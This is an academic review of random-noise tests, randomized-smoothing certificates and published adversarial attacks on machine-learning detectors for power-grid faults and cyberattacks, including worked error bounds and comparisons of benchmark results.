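A simple calculation gives the strongest conclusion that an error-free test allows. If a classifier errs with probability $q$ on each independent draw of noise, the chance of seeing no error in $N$ draws is $(1-q)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

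$$q=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac3N.$$

By the rule of three, if a classifier makes no errors in $N$ noise draws, its error rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. Ten thousand error-free draws put the rate below 0.03%. Many tests use only one draw per waveform, and a single correct draw is consistent with an error rate of up to 95% on that waveform.

The sample size used to calculate the bound must also match the claim. If a classifier correctly labels 20 noisy copies of each of 500 waveforms, those 10,000 correct answers bound its average error rate on the same 500 waveforms at 0.03%. For waveforms that the engineer has not yet seen, there are only 500 independent examples, so the bound is 0.6%.

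### From an error rate to a distance

Although an error rate alone does not determine the margin, it does limit a different distance, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of one input wrong, with $\mu$ below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, then implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within

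$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of an error, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. The theorem compares regions that have the same probability under the noise. If every region grows by the same distance in all directions, the one with a flat boundary gains the least probability. A flat boundary therefore keeps errors as far as possible from a typical noisy copy, and any other shape brings them at least as close.

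For $\mu=1\%$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.33$, so at least half of the noisy copies are within $2.33\sigma$ of an error. For the relay detectors' 192 inputs and noise at 30 dB, a perturbation of that length has an SNR of 45.5 dB, which means its RMS is 0.53% of the signal's. The inequality holds for any classifier, including decision trees and language models.

The clean input may be much farther from an error than its noisy copies are. Suppose a relay detector is correct everywhere within $15.5\sigma$ of the clean input and wrong everywhere else. About 1% of noisy copies land outside that ball, and the typical copy is only $1.7\sigma$ from its surface, while the clean input is $15.5\sigma$ from it. That larger margin is little help to a detector in service, because real measurements always carry some noise.

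The inequality also requires the error rate at a single input. DistilBERT misclassified 10.4% of samples at 30 dB, which could mean that a tenth of the inputs fail every time or that all of them fail occasionally. By adding many random draws of noise to each input, an engineer could measure its error rate and use the inequality to disprove a claim of robustness. For example, if a vendor claims that most noisy measurements around an input would still be classified correctly after any further perturbation of up to $3\sigma$, an error rate above 0.13% at that input refutes the claim.

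For each clean image, Ford and colleagues also found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the distance predicted for a flat boundary.

A network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph as "miniature poodle" when the noise had $\sigma=0.08$. If the boundary with that class were flat, it would be 0.246 from the photograph. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, but an attack that could cause any error found one at 0.024. For this photograph, estimating the margin from the rate of one kind of mistake would have overstated it about tenfold.

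Noise tests can also expose defences that do not work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for image classifiers that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The defences made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the nearby errors. A failure to improve under noise isn't conclusive, because one network for handwritten digits became more robust to small perturbations without improving under noise.

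### Randomized smoothing

Noise can support a worst-case guarantee if the engineer changes the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the plain classifier $h$ with a new one, $g$, that returns the class $h$ would choose most often across all possible noisy copies of the input. For one input, their procedure is:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and classify a small batch of noisy copies, such as 100. The most frequent answer is the candidate class.
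2. Classify a much larger batch of fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, calculate a lower confidence bound $\underline p$ on the candidate's true share of the vote.
4. If $\underline p$ is above one half, return the candidate and the certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch must be new because a class that won the first one may have been lucky, and counting the same votes again would exaggerate its share. When the method treats all other classes as a single rival, the radius is

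$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p).$$

No perturbation with an L2 norm below $R$ changes the answer of $g$. The proof asks how much a perturbation $\delta$ could reduce the winning share if the classifier were arranged as badly as possible. The worst arrangement is a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, which leaves a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

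This stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2<R$. The proof assumes nothing about $h$, so the method works for a neural network, a random forest or a language model. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

If $h$ gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $2.33\sigma$ of an error of $h$. But the same error rate guarantees that the vote $g$ gives the correct answer everywhere within $2.33\sigma$ of the clean input.

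### One input worked through

Suppose a relay detector classifies 10,000 noisy copies of one input and gets them all right. With $n$ unanimous votes, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$, which here is 0.99931. Then

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99931)\approx3.2\sigma.$$

Noise on 192 numbers has a typical length of $13.9\sigma$, so a perturbation of length $3.2\sigma$ is 12.7 dB weaker. If the signal-to-noise ratio is 30 dB, the certificate covers every perturbation more than about 42.7 dB below the signal, which means an RMS value below about 0.73% of the signal's.

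The next table shows the same calculation for other numbers of copies. The last column is based on the assumption that DistilBERT classifies the copies one after another, at the 5.39 milliseconds per sample that Saber and colleagues measured.

| Copies, all correct | Lower bound on the share | Certified radius | Covers perturbations quieter than | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 46.4% | none | none | 49 ms |
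| 100 | 93.3% | $1.50\sigma$ | 49.3 dB | 0.54 s |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | $2.46\sigma$ | 45.0 dB | 5.4 s |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | $3.20\sigma$ | 42.7 dB | 54 s |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | $3.81\sigma$ | 41.2 dB | 9 minutes |

The radius grows very slowly with the number of copies. Even with every vote correct, as in the example, going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies extends the guarantee by only 1.5 dB.

These certificates also cover changes much smaller than the attacks the relay detector is meant to catch. The 1-millisecond delay described earlier creates a false difference of about 37% of the current. A certificate for changes below 0.73% protects against someone adjusting such an attack by less than that amount to evade the detector, but it gives no assurance about a differently designed attack.

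### Why an SNR table is not a certificate

The usual test classifies one or a few noisy copies of each input, and even nine copies are too few for any certificate at 99.9% confidence. Because the test then averages over inputs, an accuracy of 99% could mean that the classifier is right on 99% of the copies of every input, in which case enough sampling would certify a radius of nearly $2.33\sigma$ for each. It could also mean that 98% of the inputs never fail and the other 2% fail half the time, so that those 2% would have no certificate.

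Even with many draws for every input, the result would certify only the vote, not the plain classifier. The artificial detector built earlier, whose errors form thin parallel sheets, would usually pass a test with 10,000 copies. This would certify the vote within a radius of $3.2\sigma$, but the plain detector would still have an error within $0.05\sigma$ of every input.

Engineers usually set $\sigma$ according to the power of each signal, so a perturbation that changes the power also changes the noise. But the proof by Cohen and colleagues requires $\sigma$ to stay the same when the signal is perturbed. A tester who wants a certificate should therefore fix $\sigma$ in volts, amperes or the detector's own scaled units and convert it to an SNR only when reporting the result.

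Discarding implausible copies can also invalidate the result, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. Suppose a filter rejects nine copies in ten, and one of two classes gets 90% of the votes among the survivors. Putting 90% into the formula gives a radius of $1.28\sigma$. But only 9% of all copies both survive and vote for that class, and 1% survive and vote for the other. Khilji and colleagues' correction uses these shares of the full total:

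$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(0.09)-\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\big]\approx0.49\sigma.$$

The shortcut is safe when the set of points the filter keeps is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In the linear model of state estimation, the conventional bad-data test keeps a convex set because the statistic $J$ is a sum of squares of linear functions. The two-sided test of Liu and colleagues does not, because it also rejects measurements with an unusually small $J$. A tester who discards copies with the two-sided test should therefore use the correction.

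To turn a noise test into a certificate, an engineer would fix $\sigma$, draw thousands of noisy copies of each test input, calculate a lower bound for each input and deploy the voting classifier. The appropriate score is certified accuracy at a stated radius, which is the share of test inputs on which the vote is correct and certified to at least that radius. At 99.9% confidence per input, the engineer could expect up to ten in 10,000 certificates to be wrong.

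### What voting costs a relay

Certifying 10,000 test inputs with 10,000 copies each would take DistilBERT about six days on the same workstation. That is acceptable for a test done once before installation, and processing copies in batches would shorten it. Voting is harder in service, because Saber and colleagues expect a differential relay to detect a fault and trip within two to three cycles, which is at most 50 milliseconds at 60 Hz. DistilBERT could classify nine copies one after another in that time, if the relay did nothing else.

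A vote during operation needs fewer copies than a certificate because it only has to identify the winner. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a vote among 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. Their voting rule abstains unless the lead is statistically clear. At 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote needs at least 11 copies, which take DistilBERT 59 milliseconds. Parallel hardware or a smaller model could make this fast enough. The GRU looks like a good candidate because noise at 30 dB hardly affects it, but Saber and colleagues did not test it with voting.

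Abstentions are also a weakness. In the design of Saber and colleagues, the relay trips unless the detector reports an attack, so an abstention would allow a false trip. With 100 copies, the ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images, and Cohen and colleagues warn that a perturbation slightly smaller than $R$ can force an abstention by splitting the vote almost evenly. A stricter certificate can guard against this. With $R=3.2\sigma$, the formula for the reduced share guarantees the winner at least 90% of the vote for perturbations up to $1.92\sigma$, which makes a clear result likely even with fairly few copies.

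### Limits in high dimension

The noise in randomized smoothing is much longer than the perturbations it protects against. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that the noise has length $\sigma\sqrt d$, while the certified radius is at most about $4\sigma$. The classifier must tolerate the full noise to be certified for this small radius, and this becomes harder as the number of independent measurements grows.

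The guarantee is weaker against attackers who can change every sample slightly. According to *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), Gaussian smoothing certifies an L-infinity radius of $R/\sqrt d$ for an input of $d$ numbers, and a wide range of other noise distributions do no better as $d$ grows. With $R=3.2\sigma$, the guarantee covers changes of up to $0.23\sigma$ in each of the relay's 192 numbers, but only $0.06\sigma$ in each of the 3,072 numbers that Oelhaf and colleagues used.

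*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives an upper limit on the L2 radius that contains a factor of $1/\sqrt d$. The limit also contains the length of the noise, which grows as $\sqrt d$ when $\sigma$ is fixed, so for Gaussian noise in high dimension the limit levels off near $5\sigma$. This is consistent with the formula for $R$, which has no $d$, and means that the radius shrinks as $d$ grows only if $\sigma$ has to shrink.

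Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate a larger $\sigma$. A detector should likewise tolerate a larger $\sigma$ at a faster sampling rate if it averages the extra samples. The radius then grows in proportion to the norm of the signal, like the margin in the earlier sampling example, so the certified SNR stays the same. Adding measurements that each carry new information does not increase the radius in this way.

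A tester can also get around the limits by using more information than the vote shares. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) discusses earlier work that obtained larger radii by using information about how the vote changes near the input. This is consistent with the optimality result of Cohen and colleagues, which applies only when the tester knows nothing beyond the vote shares.

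### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has mostly tried to reduce the amount of sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with calculations on the model's output probabilities and needs no noise-augmented training. It reports speedups of up to 494 times on two small computers, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, which are closer than a workstation to what a substation might install.

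*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation needed by weakening the guarantee. Standard smoothing used 2,000 passes through an ImageNet network per image and certified 70% of images at a radius of 0.14. The paper's check used 51 passes and certified 56%. It guarantees only that, on average, it will approve at most 5% of future inputs even though a perturbation has changed the answer.

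An average guarantee suits a relay detector poorly. Attacks make up about 7% of Saber's samples, so mistakenly approving 5% of all inputs could mean approving about two-thirds of the attacks. The guarantee also assumes that future clean inputs resemble the calibration data, which may no longer be true when the grid changes. At DistilBERT's speed, 51 passes would take 275 milliseconds, which is still too long for the relay.

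Some networks can be certified in a single pass, without noise. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose output changes by at most a known factor $K$ times the length of the input change. For a detector that classifies by the sign of $f$, the certified radius is $|f(x)|/K$. The guarantee is deterministic and covers the network itself, so it avoids the voting and the abstentions. Hu and colleagues scaled the design to more than a billion parameters, but it requires a specially built network, so it can't certify a detector a utility already owns.

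Researchers have begun to apply smoothing to signals other than images. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) uses an ensemble to make the votes more consistent, which raises the lower bound on the winning class's share. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a gas sensor. Neither study uses grid measurements, and smoothing seems largely untried on them.

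The closest application is in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which certifies a detector of attacks on computer networks using 200 noisy copies of each input. Under transferred attacks, the share of the detector's correct answers that stayed correct exceeded the certified accuracy in every case, by up to 30 percentage points. The researchers attribute the gap to a conservative confidence bound. A weak attack would also produce a gap, and so would their scoring, because certified accuracy includes inputs the detector already got wrong, while the attack results exclude them.

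A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer stays constant, but that answer may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that an input an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. Their example is a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere and so certifies every input. A fault detector that never raises an alarm would also certify every input. Cullen and colleagues also warn that access to the certificates helps an attacker, who can skip the area within each radius when searching for errors.

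### Does training on noise help against attacks?

The argument for noise augmentation as a defence is that an attacker could also find any error region large enough for random noise to hit. Training on noise shrinks such regions and can push the boundary away from the data. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, networks trained with Gaussian noise had a larger average distance to the nearest error than ordinary networks. Adversarial training increased that distance more than noise augmentation did, but improved noise tolerance less.

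The flat-boundary formula helps to explain why the benefit is modest. If training reduces the error rate under noise from 1% to 0.1%, the distance to a flat boundary grows by only a third, from $2.33\sigma$ to $3.09\sigma$. A further tenfold reduction increases it to $3.72\sigma$, and by then the network makes so few errors on the training data that they do little to change it.

Low error rates on new noisy inputs are also hard to achieve. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise at $\sigma=0.15$. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) found that adding noise to as little as 5% of the training images greatly reduced the loss on noisy test images, and that very strong noise helped less. Both results are for random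 noise, so they don't show that the networks resist attacks.

Noise augmentation can leave a network sensitive to small changes in the noise itself. In the study by Ford and colleagues, one noise-trained ImageNet network was 57% accurate on images with strong Gaussian noise. Saving those noisy images with JPEG compression, which left them looking almost the same, reduced its accuracy to 10%. The network also did worse than an ordinary one on images with artificial fog or low contrast.

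White noise is probably an inefficient way to train against attacks, because it spreads its power over directions that hardly affect the classifier's output. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives the best distribution of training perturbations for its worst-case objective, which is neither Gaussian nor equally strong in all directions. Choosing the perturbations by optimisation gave larger gains than random noise. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), combining Gaussian noise in the training inputs with correlated noise inside the network worked better than either method alone, particularly against strong attacks.

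The strongest argument for noise augmentation is that it prepares a classifier for voting over noisy copies of an input. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on the same noise they used for smoothing, since a network that has seen only clean images may misclassify most noisy copies. With $\sigma=0.25$, the vote was correct on 67% of ImageNet images and certified as correct on 49% at a radius of 0.5. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.0 made it possible to certify 12% at a radius of 3.0, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 44%.

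## Noise and attacks tried on the same detectors

A random-noise control tests a classifier on random noise of the same size as an attack, to show how much of the damage is due to size alone. The first studies to attack power-system classifiers did not include one. In *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, Chen, Tan and Deka (2018) trained a small neural network to sort voltage waveforms into four classes (normal, sag, impulse and distortion). It classified 97.5% of 200 test signals correctly. They then attacked it with perturbations transferred from a second network. Accuracy fell to 67.5% when the attack altered 40% of the samples in each signal at a strength setting of 0.1. In their introduction, they report much greater damage, with over 70% of signals misclassified, but do not name a setting.

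The strength setting of 0.1 can't be converted to decibels because the printed formula multiplies it by the gradient, and Chen, Tan and Deka do not give the gradient's size. If every altered sample instead moved by 0.1 on a wave of amplitude 1, the SNR would be 21 dB.

Niazazari and Livani (2019), in *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis*, attacked a neural network that distinguishes faults from the switching of lines and capacitor banks. The network takes 680 voltage samples from each of three places on a simulated grid, and its clean accuracy was 99.5%. A transferred attack that moved each number by 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify 76% of inputs. They describe the change as hardly noticeable, but for a sine wave that fills the scale, it is 20% of the oscillation's RMS value, or an SNR of 14 dB. Random noise that strong might have caused many errors by itself.

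They also report that attacks limited by the L1 or L2 norm succeeded less than 5% of the time. This is unsurprising if the budgets were numerically the same, because moving all 2,040 numbers by 0.07 gives an L2 norm of about 3.2, 45 times an L2 budget of 0.07.

### A network trained on noise at 30 dB

*Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides a better comparison because its signals already contained random noise. The researchers simulated 255,000 waveforms of 640 samples each, in 17 classes and all at an SNR of 30 dB, and trained a convolutional network on three quarters of them. The network they chose to attack was 98.46% accurate on the remaining quarter, so random noise at 30 dB caused errors on at most 1.54% of those waveforms.

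They report the size of each attack as the average ratio of the perturbation's L2 norm to the signal's, which converts directly to decibels.

| Perturbation | Share of signal | SNR | On a 230 V supply | Errors or changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise already in the signals | 3.2% | 30 dB | 7.3 V | 1.5% |
| Computed for each signal | 0.5% | 46 dB | 1.2 V | 98% |
| One waveform added to every signal | 2.6% | 32 dB | 6.0 V | 74% |
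| Fast gradient sign method | 77% | 2 dB | 177 V | 88% |

The perturbation computed for each signal was 16 dB weaker than the noise the network tolerated. Its average length is $4\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the 30 dB noise, which closely matches the earlier example of a flat boundary at that distance. The true margins may be shorter.

Some of the changed answers would matter little to an engineer. For example, the attack changed the answer for some signals from "sag with harmonics" to "harmonics with sag", which are separate classes among the 17.

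The single waveform is perhaps more worrying, because an attacker could prepare it in advance and add it to any signal. It was slightly weaker than the random noise in the data, but it changed 74% of test answers when Tian and colleagues computed it from 20,000 training signals. With only 5,000, it changed 28%.

The fast gradient sign method changed fewer of the network's answers than the perturbation computed for each signal, even though its own perturbation was about 150 times as large. A tester who used only this method would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness. At 2 dB, the test also needed a random-noise control, because noise nearly as strong as the signal could do much of the same damage.

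Transferred attacks also gave a misleading result when the perturbations were made for individual signals. Tian and colleagues trained substitute networks on 5% to 20% of the training data and used them to compute perturbations. The individual perturbations fooled the target only 3.5% to 5.3% of the time, barely more than its ordinary error rate, probably because each was just large enough to cross the substitute's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is in a slightly different place. But the waveform added to every signal transferred almost perfectly and made 73% to 76% of the target's answers wrong.

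Tian's network, which was trained on noisy data, handled noise at 30 dB far better than Chen, Yu and Muttaqi's network, which was trained on clean data. But training on noise did not protect Tian's network from a much weaker attack.

Tian and colleagues also retrained the network on attacked signals. Its accuracy rose from 2% to about 93% on signals with perturbations computed against the old network, but fell to about 83% on ordinary signals. When they computed new perturbations against the retrained network, they found that its robustness had improved by 200% after three rounds of training. If that means the perturbation needed to fool the network tripled in length, it was still weaker than the noise in the data, with an SNR of about 36 dB.

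### Random noise beside three attacks

In *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids*, Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues (2022) simulated short circuits on a standard 13-node distribution grid and trained networks to identify the fault's zone, its type, or both. They tested the networks with random noise as a control and with three white-box attacks: the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation.

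At a perturbation budget of 0.04, the network's accuracy on fault type fell from 0.46 to 0.09 under the fast gradient sign method, 0.05 under the iterative version and 0.16 under Carlini-Wagner. Random noise reduced accuracy far less at every budget plotted. Guessing among the 11 equally common fault types would score 0.09, so the iterative attack left the network less accurate than guessing.

An attack can also have a small effect. When Ardito and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make the classifier predict one particular wrong zone, accuracy fell only from 0.71 to 0.63. Other attacks at the same budget lowered it to between 0.16 and 0.28.

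These results are limited by the networks' low accuracy, since a classifier that identifies the fault type correctly 46% of the time is too inaccurate for use in a relay. They are also limited because the perturbations changed 48 extracted features, such as energy, maximum and skewness, instead of the voltages themselves. An attacker who alters a voltage changes many features together, and some combinations of features may not correspond to any waveform. For example, if the energy feature is the square of the norm feature, neither can change without the other. The random noise was not restricted to possible combinations either, so comparing it with the attack is still informative, but the comparison does not show what someone with access to the meters could do.

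### Eight kinds of detector

Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, tested whether quantum machine learning makes better detectors. They compared eight kinds of detector under several attacks, a random-noise control and simulated sensor noise, and simulated the quantum models on ordinary computers. Their main finding is that choices in the evaluation can determine the outcome.

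Their main data set is public and comes from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It was recorded on a test bench with two generators, two power lines and four relays, each with a PMU. Each of its 78,368 rows holds 128 numbers, including phasors and entries from relay and network logs. Attacks make up 71% of the rows and natural events make up the rest. The detector has to tell them apart.

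Six of the models are classical: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM (another method that combines many decision trees) and a small neural network. The support vector machine uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a measure of similarity that decreases with distance. The quantum-kernel model is also a support vector machine, but it measures similarity with a quantum circuit. The variational quantum classifier is a quantum circuit with trainable parameters. Every model had 50 tuning trials.

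The quantum-kernel model needs a lot of computation when there are many inputs and training rows. For most of the attacks, Islam and Shihavuddin therefore compressed the 128 numbers to eight weighted combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible, and for this comparison they trained the models on 2,000 rows. They measured the change to each of the eight numbers in standard deviations (SD) of that number across the training data. If 1 SD counts as the signal level, a change of 0.5 SD in every number has an SNR of 6 dB. These decibel values are not comparable with those for raw waveforms.

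Random guessing in proportion to the class frequencies gives a macro-F1 of 0.50, and labelling every row an attack gives about 0.415. In the next table, the common attack changes inputs by up to 0.5 standard deviations (SD). It is white-box for the neural network and the variational classifier, and Islam and Shihavuddin transferred it from the neural network to the others. The lowest score is the result under the most damaging attack within 0.5 SD.

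| Model | Clean macro-F1 | Common attack | Lowest score | Answers changed by noise of 0.5 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum kernel | 0.563 | 0.499 | 0.007 | 45% |
| Variational quantum classifier | 0.476 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 25% |
| XGBoost | 0.620 | 0.340 | 0.088 | 27% |
| LightGBM | 0.634 | 0.373 | 0.103 | 24% |
| Logistic regression | 0.514 | 0.431 | 0.110 | 8% |
| RBF support vector machine | 0.587 | 0.415 | 0.143 | 24% |
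| Random forest | 0.616 | 0.367 | 0.195 | 18% |
| Neural network | 0.465 | 0.289 | 0.282 | 3% |

The quantum-kernel model's clean score was barely above guessing, and the common attack reduced it to the level of guessing. Because that drop was small, the model kept 89% of its clean score, which makes it look the most robust.

### What the noise tests missed

Gaussian sensor noise at 10 dB lowered macro-F1 by 0.08 for the quantum-kernel model, 0.09 for XGBoost, 0.12 for LightGBM, 0.13 for the random forest and 0.17 for the RBF support vector machine. The other three models' scores did not fall. These figures are weak evidence that the quantum models tolerate noise well, because the quantum-kernel model fell from 0.56 to slightly below guessing, and the three models whose scores did not fall were close to guessing before the noise.

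A white-box attack on the quantum-kernel model, using changes of up to 0.3 SD, cut its accuracy from 0.56 to 0.01, far worse than guessing. A transferred attack in the same run left accuracy at 0.52, and random noise of 0.3 SD left it between 0.49 and 0.53. The transferred attack and the noise each removed most of the model's small advantage over guessing.

A separate run on 200 rows covered a range of sizes. The macro-F1 scores below are for white-box attacks.

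| Largest change to each number | SNR | Quantum kernel | RBF support vector machine | Variational quantum classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 SD | 40 dB | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 SD | 26 dB | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 SD | 20 dB | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 SD | 10.5 dB | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 SD | 6 dB | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 1 SD | 0 dB | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

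Both kernel models already scored worse than guessing at an adversarial perturbation of 0.01 SD. The RBF model scored 0.16 at 0.1 SD but 0.39 at 0.5 SD, because the larger perturbation pushes inputs so far from the training examples that the model labels nearly all of them as attacks. Testing only at 0.5 SD would miss the lower score.

The noise tests were a better guide to vulnerability to attack when the researchers counted changed answers instead of lost score. The share of answers changed by noise of 0.5 SD ranks the eight models in nearly the same order as their lowest scores under attack, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. The score lost to 10 dB sensor noise has a rank correlation of about -0.2 with vulnerability to attack. Much of the difference is due to the variational classifier. Noise changed a quarter of its answers, but a model that is guessing can change many answers without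 losing any score.

The close agreement is based on only eight models and 100 test rows, so it may not hold elsewhere. It also applies to the order of the models, not to the amount of damage. Noise changed 8% of logistic regression's answers, which gave no reason to expect its score of 0.11 under attack.

### When noise exposes a failed attack

The noise control also revealed an error in one of the attacks. HopSkipJump queries a model, uses only its predictions to search for the closest point at which the prediction changes, and reports the distance to that point. With about 600 queries per row, it reported a median distance of 3.4 SD for the quantum-kernel model, averaged over ten restarts, against 0.01 to 0.88 SD for the classical models. By this measure the quantum-kernel model was the hardest to attack, but random noise of only 0.5 SD changed 45% of its predictions.

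The results for individual rows show that the median of 3.4 SD is too high. The two figures alone don't prove this, because a median of 3.4 SD allows almost half of the rows to be much closer to an error. Islam and Shihavuddin added three draws of noise to each of the 100 test rows. The model called 67 of those rows attacks, and at least one draw changed the answer for 51 of the 67. Each of those 51 rows therefore has an error within 0.5 SD, so the true median over all 100 rows is at most 0.5 SD.

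The result is the same when counting only the rows where at least two of the three noise draws changed the detector's answer. There were 28 such rows out of 67, and for 22 to 27 of them, the error HopSkipJump found was more than 0.5 SD away.

The likely cause is the attack's search method, which starts from a random point that the model classifies differently and repeatedly halves the distance to the original input. If the line between them crosses the decision boundary several times, the search can stop at a crossing far from that input. Islam and Shihavuddin checked random lines within 0.5 SD of the test rows and found that the quantum-kernel model's answer changed more than once along 26% of them, compared with 17% for the RBF model. They did not check the lines that HopSkipJump followed, so the explanation is unproven.

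In a new set of runs, raising the number of queries from about 600 to about 10,900 lowered the quantum-kernel model's median reported distance to an error from 2.7 SD to 0.42 SD, below the neural network's 0.72 SD. By the rule the researchers had fixed in advance, the model's apparent robustness was an effect of too few queries. But the attack still overestimated the distance to 18 to 22 of the 28 errors. The lower median doesn't show this because it combines two very different groups. Rows that the model classified as natural had errors about 0.01 SD away, while the reported median for rows it classified as attacks was still 4.1 SD.

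Square, another query-based attack, uses the model's scores as well as its answers. With about 600 queries per row, it lowered the quantum-kernel model's result to 0.007, the lowest of any model.

If random noise changes a classifier's answer at a shorter distance than the one reported for the attack, the attack has failed to find the nearest error for that input. This check is simple to repeat, and three extra predictions per row were enough here. However, noise that changes nothing cannot confirm the attack's distance.

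The check also works best with few inputs, because the $\sqrt d$ gap between noise and margin is only 2.8 for these eight numbers but 25 for a 640-sample waveform. It could easily miss a failed attack on a waveform classifier.

### Near-copies and other choices in the evaluation

The data set consists of 15 files in which neighbouring rows are almost identical. If the rows are split at random, 46% of the test rows have a near-copy in the training data. LightGBM, using all 128 numbers, scored 0.905 on such a split. When Islam and Shihavuddin kept whole files out of the training data, the same model scored 0.594, mostly because it misclassified natural events as attacks. Five earlier studies they checked had reported scores of 0.89 to 0.94 on this data set, and all five used rows from every file for both training and testing.

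Near-copies of test rows in the training data could also distort a noise test. A test row with a little noise added may still be closer to its copy than to any other training row, so a model that has memorised the copy would seem to tolerate noise.

Islam and Shihavuddin list seven choices that changed a result on this data set. They repeated the tests on control-system data from a laboratory gas pipeline, using thresholds for success set beforehand.

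| Choice | Effect on the main data | Same effect on the gas data? |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows or whole files for testing | LightGBM scores 0.905 or 0.594 | Yes, barely |
| How well the substitute model fits | Attacks transfer 4.6 times as strongly in one direction as in the other, or about equally | No |
| Which models receive a white-box attack | Quantum kernel scores 0.52 or 0.01 | Yes |
| What the attack tries to achieve | Quantum kernel scores 0.01, or never less than 0.44 | Yes |
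| Attack size at which the tester reads the score | RBF model keeps 69% or 24% of its clean score | In part |
| Random starting point of HopSkipJump | Median distance between 0.57 and 4.99 SD | In part |
| Whether the tester adds a noise control | The reported 3.4 SD stands or falls | No |

The second row of the table covers adversarial attacks between the neural network and the variational classifier. The original neural network seemed robust because it classified 97% of the data rows as attacks, so adversarial attacks could change few of its predictions. A version that weighted both classes equally removed this imbalance.

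The noise result did not reproduce on the gas data, where noise changed about as many answers for the quantum-kernel model as for the RBF model (a ratio of 0.97). This quantum model is therefore not always extremely sensitive to noise. The logic of the control does not depend on that result. On two simulated grids, none of the four tested choices reproduced in full.

The weakness of the attacked models is a more serious limitation. Their clean scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, and several misclassified more than half of unperturbed natural events as attacks. To address this, Islam and Shihavuddin tested a neural network that used all 128 numbers and had a clean score of 0.776. A white-box attack of 0.1 SD cut its score to about 0.09, or 12% of the clean score. They also retrained the kernel models with whole files held out. The white-box attack still reduced the quantum-kernel model's score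 to 0.03 and 0.01 on two such splits, so its vulnerability does not come from the near-copies.

Macro-F1 does not show what an operator would see during an attack. For models that used all 128 numbers, Islam and Shihavuddin set the alarm threshold to allow 1% false alarms and applied a transferred attack of 0.5 SD. LightGBM's false-alarm rate rose from 0.7% to 92%. The share of attacks the random forest caught fell from 66% to 1%, and it raised hardly any false alarms. Operators would easily notice LightGBM's false alarms, but the random forest's lack of alarms would look like normal operation.

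### Noise as a defence

Islam and Shihavuddin also tested a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the inputs during both training and use. They chose the amount of noise on separate validation data, where the defence was worth using for only two models, logistic regression and the variational classifier. Under the Square attack, the variational classifier's score rose by 0.091, more than the 0.05 threshold they had set in advance.

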